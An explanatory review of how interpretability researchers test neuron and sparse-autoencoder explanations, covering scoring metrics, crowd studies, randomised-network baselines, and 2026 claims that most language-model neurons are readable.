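Random deletions and additions only crudely imitate real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image network with real categories. They replaced each category with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. They describe the results as essentially identical, and no metric crossed the 90% threshold. But AUC detected the broader category for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% for random additions, so the random test can be harsher than a test with realistic mistakes.

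They also tried the metrics on neurons whose concepts they already knew, mostly from the last layer of a network, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Precision got 0.80, even though it had failed the missing labels test. Recall got 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. A metric can therefore fail a test and still pick out the right concept from a list, at least for last-layer neurons, which may not be typical.

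Passing both tests doesn't make a metric reliable either. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the neurons in one network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while those for all the other metrics stayed the same. The change needn't affect the network's output, because the next layer can subtract the 1 again. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts each list's average before computing cosine similarity, and the researchers recommend using it instead.

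### A crowd study beyond the top images

Measuring correlation with human judges requires them to label images across the whole range of activations, including the many that barely activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600. Labelling a small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 180 will contain no examples of it about five times out of six.

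The study, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let āᵢ and c̄ᵢ be the activation and the label for image i, after subtracting each list's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of āᵢc̄ᵢ over all images, so images where this product is large matter most. The best probability of choosing image i is

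q*(i) ∝ |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|

But c̄ᵢ is what the raters are supposed to provide. The researchers therefore replaced it with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image, and mixed in some ordinary random sampling:

q(i) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2 p(i)

Here p(i) is the same for every image. The researchers multiply each sampled product by p(i)/q(i), so an image with ten times its normal chance of selection counts one-tenth as much. The random part gives every image some chance of selection, even if SigLIP wrongly rates it as irrelevant, and limits each image's weight to five times normal. Top-and-random sampling also picks strongly activating images more often, but it doesn't apply this correction.

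Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. (This factor was about 30 in the 2025 version of the study.) Combining the raters' answers with Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

In this version, the researchers estimated that raters were wrong about 23% of the time. They tried two priors for the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has looked at it. One was fixed at 5%, and SigLIP estimated the other separately for each image.

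### Which explanations did best

The researchers first used SigLIP alone to compare eight ways of explaining neurons in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection did poorly, with an average correlation of 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16. Its dataset, Broden, lacks many of the animal species that neurons in these late layers respond to. The method also expects a map of activations, but each ViT neuron in the study produced only one number per image.

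Five methods went on to the crowd study, which covered 100 random neurons from each network. For each neuron and explanation, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of 180 images. The study cost $2,160. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
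| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. It ranked first in this comparison even though the study limited it to one concept per neuron. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. INVERT uses inverse AUC to choose among concepts in labelled images. MAIA and DnD use language models to write descriptions, but they focus on the top activations, which tends to make the descriptions too specific. The descriptions also varied more in quality, and MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as an explanation. Both methods used language models from 2024,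 so they might do better with newer ones.

The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than the ranking suggests. With the SigLIP prior, it was significantly better than every other method on both networks. With the fixed prior, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network. Linear Explanations also uses a SigLIP model to find its concepts, so a SigLIP prior could make the same mistakes and raise the method's score. Oikarinen and Weng developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, and they helped run the study.

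### What the raters could judge

The Mechanical Turk workers weren't experts, and combining their answers can correct careless mistakes but not a lack of knowledge they all share. The study's task page asked workers to select every image containing, for example, a ground beetle, and suggested an image search if they didn't know the term. The researchers estimated that a task with 15 images took about 15 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up. They acknowledge that a crowd study might therefore favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for those.

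Agreement between workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test with known answers, the workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77, so more careful or knowledgeable raters could improve the results considerably. Some of the disagreement came from explanations too vague for any rater to apply consistently.

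SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than the study's combination of human ratings and SigLIP, although the researchers call human evaluation the gold standard. With the fixed prior, matching SigLIP alone took about 800 human judgements per neuron, more than the 540 the study collected. That comparison used ImageNet categories that the researchers chose because they were fairly unambiguous, and SigLIP might do worse on unusual textures or patterns.

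The study covers only late layers of two networks, and Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers, where Broden's labels are more suitable. The study's correlations also measure only which images activate a neuron, not what the neuron contributes to the output.

Even the best method averaged about 0.2. A few neurons scored much higher. One in ViT-B/16, which seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, scored above 0.5. But one ResNet-50 neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could have described it well. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that scores of this kind don't separate the quality of an explanation from the interpretability of the unit. A low average could mean that the methods missed good descriptions or that the neurons had no good descriptions.

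## Explanations found in networks with random weights

A high score is also ambiguous, because a label can accurately describe a latent even in a network that has learned nothing. Part of what makes a latent easy to describe comes from the text passing through the network. To measure how large that part is, researchers can use a randomised baseline, repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. Random directions in BERT had already produced coherent sets of top-activating sentences, so there was reason to expect that random networks would also score well.

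### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
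|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | learned | random |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random | random |
| Step 0 | random, from before training | random, from before training |
| Control | new noise at every token | learned |

The re-randomised versions replace the learned weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. Step 0 is the model as its developers initialised it, and its weights can be much larger or smaller than the learned ones. In the control, a word such as "dog" gets a different list of numbers each time it appears, so nothing in the input identifies the word. Heap and colleagues expected explanations of the control to do no better than chance.

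They trained a separate SAE on each layer they studied, covering every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score them. The main score came from fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. They summarised its judgements as an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen passage with the right tokens marked above one with the wrong tokens marked. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

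Trained and random networks often had similar scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scoring gave similar results, as did training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, concluded that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The January 2026 revision, which appeared at ICLR as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is more careful. It says that the scores for trained and random networks are similar "in many settings", but that this doesn't mean SAEs fail to find meaningful latents in trained networks. The experiments support only the narrower claim, because the latents themselves were quite different in the two kinds of network.

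### What the scores missed

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy H is zero if the latent activates on a single token, and it rises as the activation spreads more evenly over more tokens. It rose with depth in trained networks but stayed low at every layer in random networks, so the random networks' latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

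The paper's appendix lists two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. These are their averages for the earlier and later layers:

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
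| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure averages only eight latents, so small differences mean little. But the pattern matches the paper's results for its full samples, and it suggests that networks with similar overall scores can show opposite trends. The trained network's latents became more varied in the later layers and their scores fell, while the random networks' latents stayed simple and easy to explain.

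One latent in layer 24 of a random network activated only on the word "vegetables". The explainer correctly identified this, and its explanation scored 0.960. In layer 28 of the trained network, a latent's five published examples all concerned the company Procter & Gamble, but the explainer described it as responding to short fragments of words, an explanation that scored 0.713. Comparing the two networks by these scores would favor the random one, even though it had learned nothing.

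A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The explainer described another latent in a random network as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, and this scored 0.946. The published examples contain "couple", "parcourez" and "découvrir", which share only the letters "cou". (Perhaps the explainer had seen "merci beaucoup".)

Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, since it was also high for the control, whose latents had no pattern that the explainer could describe. The trained network stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a high score. For instance, one in layer 16 activated on many different numbers in addresses and other formal text, and its explanation scored 0.957.

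Single-token latents also occur in trained networks. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million latents from five models and found the single-token ones concentrated in the first layer. An average score across single-token and more complex latents therefore depends partly on how many single-token latents the SAE contains.

### True labels in a network that has learned nothing

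These explanations can be true even though the network's weights are random. The "vegetables" latent does activate on "vegetables". A random network assigns each token a fixed list of numbers and applies the same calculation to it every time, so information about the word survives from layer to layer.

Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model of superposition. Suppose a long list z records which concepts are present in the input, with most entries zero, and each column of a matrix D is the direction for one concept. Ignoring noise, the activations are x = Dz. If the next layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result is

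Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z stays the same, so an SAE may still recover z.

Real layers also apply functions that this algebra leaves out, and a random network may itself create some sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one built from known sparse concepts and one of noise. SAEs could describe the first kind with much less activity than the second before the data entered the network, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. The researchers leave open whether large random networks mostly preserve structure or mostly create it. The control suggests that created structure isn't enough for a good explanation, because the explainer also needs the activations to follow something in the text.

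So an explanation can accurately describe a latent without being evidence that the network learned anything. This matters to someone using the explanation to show that training gave the network a concept of vegetables, or that the network uses the latent to produce its output, but not to someone who only wants to detect the word "vegetables".

### The earlier comparison with shuffled weights

More than a year earlier, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) had compared trained and random networks and found a clear difference. The researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. They made the random version by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix.

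Many latents from the shuffled network responded to single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others were active in parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not sensibly describe which parts. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

This result and the later findings conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found many single-token latents in random networks, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models, of which a one-layer model is an extreme case. The main difference is that Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents themselves, where the contrast was visible, while Heap and colleagues mostly compared average scores. But people inspecting latents may give up sooner on those they know come from a random network. Bricken and colleagues used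 a blinded annotator to compare latents with neurons, but reported no blind ratings for the shuffled network. They did publish its latents so that readers could judge for themselves.

Bricken and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the examples. An SAE learns from a layer's activations and receives no information about what the rest of the network does with them, so if a latent's effect on the output fits its label, patterns in the input can't fully explain the fit. For example, one of their latents activates on DNA sequences and raises the probability of tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". This match is evidence that the trained network uses the latent for DNA. Fuzzing scores can't provide this evidence because they concern only the text that activates a latent.

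### Putting the randomness in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE rather than the network. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model. In a milder version, called the soft-frozen decoder, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

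They scored explanations by how often GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether a latent was active in a passage. A fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one about 0.88. That sounds damning, but a direction in the soft-frozen version can move a long way. If r is the starting direction and t is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This d meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with t, so it can learn a lot about t, and the encoder was also free to learn. The stricter baseline with a random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

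The soft-frozen SAE also matched the trained one (0.73 and 0.72) on a causal test in which researchers edited latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. With a completely random decoder, the score fell to about 0.6. This weakens the case for treating any causal success as proof of a good latent. It leaves the DNA argument mostly intact, because the editing test involves learning which of many latents to change, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared a single latent's label with that latent's own effect.

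Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions so that they could check whether an SAE's latents matched them. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth type, which Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%. Like Heap and colleagues, they present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

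### The dead salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar failures from across the field and compares them to the brain scan of a dead salmon. The false findings in that scan, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), came from the number of tests. A typical scan contains about 130,000 small volumes called voxels. A test that wrongly reports activity in one of every 1,000 inactive voxels will produce about 130 false findings per scan. The simplest remedy is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a voxel counts as active only if its result would arise by chance less than about once in 2.6 million tests.

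The 2025 paper examined a comparable case in AI, a version of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

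The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The dead fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, so every finding was an accident that a stricter threshold could remove. A BERT with random weights, however, receives the words of the review and represents "terrible" with the same initial list of numbers each time. The probe can therefore find real information about sentiment, and correcting for the number of tests won't remove that finding. The paper says that the problem in AI is more fundamental than the statistical oversight in the salmon study.

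Its first remedy is to compare a result with random networks instead of random guessing. Let T be any measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher calculates T for the trained network, repeats the analysis on B random networks, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The researchers ran this test with 20 versions of BERT with random weights. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the results for the middle layers remained significant.

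With 20 random networks, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If just one random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.095, which is not significant at the 5% level. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, particularly since the trained network's advantage seemed to grow in the later layers. Twenty random networks are also too few to correct for testing all twelve of BERT's layers. Dividing the 5% threshold by twelve would require at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

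### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards such a test as only a first step. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be wrong and needs a statement of how uncertain it is. An explanation then works as a simplified model of the network, and its quality depends on how well it answers questions about the real one. A researcher has to specify the questions, the explanations under consideration and a measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

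L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a neuron label, a question might be how active the neuron is on a given passage, the candidates might be all short English phrases, and D might be the squared difference between the predicted and real activation. If the researcher also wants the label to predict what happens when someone switches the neuron off, that has to be among the questions. A label that does well on the first kind of question can fail on the second, as many of GPT-4's explanations did when Huang and colleagues tested them causally.

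Since researchers can ask only a limited number of questions, the measured error is uncertain, and several labels may do about equally well. The paper therefore recommends reporting a set of plausible explanations instead of a single best one. The bootstrap sets from Yan and colleagues are an example, though they reflect only the uncertainty from sampling inputs. The 2025 paper also recommends testing explanations against rival accounts of what the network computes. It is more a proposal than a finished method, and its experiments cover probes, not neuron labels.

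### Testing one neuron label

Suppose a researcher has searched a layer of 3,000 neurons for one that responds to apologies, and wants to claim that training produced it. The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher first settles on a measure, such as the correlation between the neuron's activation and whether a passage contains an apology, and calculates it on text not used in the search. The result is 0.55.

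The next step is to create 199 random versions of the network and repeat the search in each. It wouldn't be fair to compare the chosen neuron with a random neuron from each version, because the researcher picked the best of 3,000. The baseline should have the same number of chances, so in each random network the researcher again picks the neuron that fits "apologies" best and scores it on the separate text. If three of the 199 reach 0.55, then

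p = (1 + 3)/(199 + 1) = 0.02

The researcher should also report the size of the difference. If the best neurons in the random networks average 0.40, perhaps because some of them respond to "sorry", most of the original 0.55 doesn't depend on training.

A researcher who began with a neuron and asked a language model to explain it needs a different baseline. The same model should also explain neurons in the random networks, and the researcher should compare the scores of its labels, whatever those labels are. This tests whether such a high score is unusual, but not whether an apology neuron is unusual.

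The comparison also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Learned embeddings may already give "sorry" and "apologise" similar vectors, so a random network that keeps them tests only what training adds in the later layers. To test the effect of training as a whole, the embeddings must be randomised too.

A label can fail this test and still describe its neuron accurately. If 150 of the 199 random networks had a neuron that fitted "the word *vegetables*" as well as the trained network's neuron did, p would be about 0.76, and the label's fit would not be evidence of learning.

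Passing the test doesn't show that "apologies" is the right label, because "the word *sorry*" might pass too. As with the two descriptions of neuron 892, the researcher can tell them apart only by using passages that fit one label but not the other, such as "the house was in a sorry state".

Computing time limits how many random networks a researcher can use, especially for SAEs. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each version of Pythia-6.9B, so 199 random versions would take nearly 14,000 hours. With only one random version, p can't fall below 0.5. Testing a neuron label takes much less computing time, because the researcher only has to run the text through each random network and doesn't have to train an autoencoder.

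## Neurons judged unreadable by 2023 and readable in 2026

An interpreter can read too much into a neuron's examples, but can also miss a pattern and wrongly conclude that none exists. Failing to find a pattern is evidence against one only if the search would probably have found it. By 2023, researchers had judged most neurons in language models unreadable, and much of the field had moved to sparse autoencoders as a result. In late 2026, several researchers, including one who had helped make the case that neurons were unreadable, argued that the earlier readers had missed patterns that were there.

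### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 introduction to circuits by Olah, Cammarata and others, made it a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. It was considered polysemantic because the images that strongly activate it fall into two unrelated groups when sorted by the objects they show.

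*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a feature for cars connected to many neurons in the next layer, including some that looked like dog detectors. Researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in neurons that mainly detected something else.

Superposition explains why a network might do this. Suppose it has only two neurons and needs to represent cats, cars and cups. It can give each concept its own direction across the two neurons:

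cat = (½, √3/2), car = (½, −√3/2), cup = (−1, 0)

Neuron 1 outputs ½ for a cat and ½ for a car, so someone who studies only that neuron will see it respond to both. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart. Multiplying each of the two neurons' outputs by the matching component of the cat direction and adding the results gives 1 for a cat and −½ for a car or a cup, and a later neuron can set negative values to zero. When a cat and a car appear together, the reading for each falls to ½, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur at the same time.

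A network could store the concepts equally well with all three directions rotated by the same angle, but neuron 1 would then mix them differently. If networks store concepts like this, the mixture in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, so naming neurons one by one is hopeless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the directions instead.

Superposition would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but finding neurons that seem to do so doesn't establish superposition. The person interpreting them may have failed to notice what the things have in common. The car circuit mattered because it seemed to rule out this possibility.

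### A median score of zero

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described neurons that match clean features as apparently rare in large language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) went further and wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A human annotator rated neurons and SAE latents on a rubric, out of 14 points, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it.

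Blinding prevents favouritism in a comparison, but it doesn't help a reader notice a pattern that the examples, or the tool's display of them, obscure. The low score is therefore stronger evidence of what one careful person could find in a very small model with the tools of 2023 than of what was there to find.

Automated evidence also suggested that most neurons were unreadable. GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, or 1.7%. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure and adds that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models had found polysemantic ones.

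### Cammarata's second reading

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata withdrew the interpretation he had helped establish. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had also started the OpenAI project that produced the GPT-4 explanations. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

On Cammarata's new account, 4e:55 detects V shapes, not cats or cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), lists other things that excite it, including a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation.

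This is a better explanation than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to flames. It also makes testable predictions. Covering the V in a photograph of a cat should stop the neuron from activating, even though the cat is still recognisable, and a V drawn on a blank background should activate it.

Cammarata attributes much of the original mistake to weak tools. Feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it excites a neuron as much as possible, tended to add details that were common in the training photographs. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in images for neurons that did not respond specifically to animals, and researchers named the neurons after those details. According to 雷峰网, his group constrained the program to excite a neuron by the same route through the network that real photographs take, and looked at what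 suppresses each neuron as well as what excites it.

The group also redescribed the "dog neurons" in the car circuit. After tracing the connections and ablating parts of the circuit, it concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, such as many of the dogs in ImageNet and cars seen from the front. Later layers use this information to recognise both dogs and cars.

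Cammarata's most important objection to the old reading doesn't depend on that description. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read the combination back out, as in the two-neuron example. He reports that no later neuron does. He also says that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. The lack of other examples is weaker evidence, because many researchers stopped looking at neurons once they had accepted superposition.

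### Misread networks and messy networks

Better reading explains only part of the change since 2020, because the networks changed too. Cammarata also thinks that the late layers of InceptionV1 really were messy, and researchers at the time could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames the network's architecture, and says that later improvements meant to help deep layers learn also happened to make them more readable. In a network with those improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Readers who gave up on the original last layer were therefore not simply careless.

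He trained the improved network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. He says a network with too few neurons generalises more broadly instead of packing unrelated things together.

A more extreme experiment, which 雷峰网 describes, reduced 480 neurons in an early layer to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the ten neurons then responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others responded to many kinds of circles. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the ten should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features.

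This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't by itself produce arbitrary mixtures. It is a weaker test of superposition, which works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, often several at once, so packing them into shared neurons would cause constant interference. A fairer test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer that represents rare things, such as particular people or places.

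### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Older networks often set negative values to zero, but a neuron in most current language models multiplies two numbers:

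a = SiLU(g · x) × (v · x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and v are learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so it acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation a has the same sign as v · x, and the neuron can do different things for positive and negative a.

The 90% can't be compared directly with earlier figures for whole neurons, because it counts poles. If a neuron responds to ships at its positive pole and to recipes at its negative pole, counting neurons gives one neuron with two unrelated functions, while counting poles gives two poles with one function each. Counting poles is reasonable, since the rest of the network can distinguish positive from negative activations.

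Readers also have to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that his figure depends on "the threshold for counting weak activations" and on "what you view as 'one thing'". One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but at lower activations it also responds to voyages in general and to steam engines. Readers might count one job or three, depending on how strict they are. For strong activations alone, his closer checks suggest that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though he describes these samples as relatively small.

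Some of the *Titanic* neuron's functions seemed unrelated for a different reason. The neuron was often active when "boat" was the next word, but the tool used to assess its context checked only the preceding words. A reader of the tool's output could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the neuron was polysemantic.

Cammarata doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and says he included a number partly because early reviewers wanted one. He cares more about why one neuron responds to several things. He explains this by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows during training as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

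A patient reader can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in fields of flowers. Each link is plausible, but so would be many links that the network never made. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training offer a way to check. If "diy" was the connecting link, the neuron should have responded to it before it responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. The test would be stronger if someone wrote down the expected order before looking at the saved copies.

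### Descriptions that have to predict something

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues (November 2026) examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and depends less on anyone's impression of relatedness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already given some reason to expect neurons to do well. It found that the neurons inside a model's layers give as sparse a description of its activity as SAE latents do.

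Tigges and colleagues first tested which activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of those they were studying on each pass through the model. The model's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two studies divide the range of activations differently. In a corpus of billions of tokens, the top 3% contains millions of activations, so an interpreter who reads the top twenty sees only a tiny fraction of them.

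The researchers then grouped each neuron's important activations into "modes", according to which earlier components drove the neuron and what later components did with its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping by connections is an improvement on grouping by topic because it depends on how the network processes the activations rather than on which ones seem similar to a reader. The study includes random-direction baselines, since a short list of modes would mean little if random directions gave equally short ones. People still have to decide how different two patterns of connections must be to count as separate modes.

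AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. In three further tests, a model that saw only the description had to use it. A wrong description could fail these tests even if it sounded sensible.

In the detection test, the model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Random text makes this fairly easy because it rarely contains near misses, as Huang and colleagues pointed out about "the years 2000 and 2001". The figure also wouldn't carry over to a search for rare events, where even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct finds, as it did for the crowd workers looking for lizards.

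Simulation was a harder test. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A description that only loosely fits the text can't achieve that, because the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's real ones. The result doesn't extend to weak activations, where Cammarata says most of the disputed "related things" are.

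The model also wrote new text from the description, and some of it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions contain something the neurons respond to, but not that the descriptions are complete. If a neuron responds to all animals and its description is "dogs", a passage that mentions dogs many times might still activate it more strongly than anything in the corpus.

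Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a short description covers the activations that matter. This is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay makes, and it is easier to check.

### Reading a neuron by its output

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asked what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most people interpreting neurons had asked what makes them fire.

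Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, w. It multiplies w by its activation, a, which changes with the text, and adds the result to the running total that the model's layers pass along. However varied the inputs are, the neuron can therefore only move the total along one line, forwards or backwards.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In both cases the neuron adds "John". The automated description from the method of Choi and colleagues covers only when the neuron activates, and it doesn't mention the name.

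The neuron's sign makes it harder to read. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds w multiplied by a negative number. To take some invented figures, suppose that adding w once lowers the model's score for "John" by 0.5. With an activation of −3, the neuron changes the score by

−3 × −0.5 = +1.5

Someone who looked at w without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

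The "an" neuron in GPT-2 is a similar case, since its examples look unrelated until the reader notices the next word. "John" is a clean example because the output is a single name. Other neurons write something less obvious, especially in early layers, where many later layers will transform the result before the model chooses a word. To translate these outputs into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when a number near the start changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text. If J is the average for a layer and u is the direction that the model associates with a particular word, then the neuron's push towards that word is roughly

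u · J(a × w)

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, which corrupts the J-lens. Their improved version mostly works by discarding groups of positions that give poor readings, and it then filters out spurious words. These repairs are sensible, but someone must again decide which readings are poor and which words are spurious.

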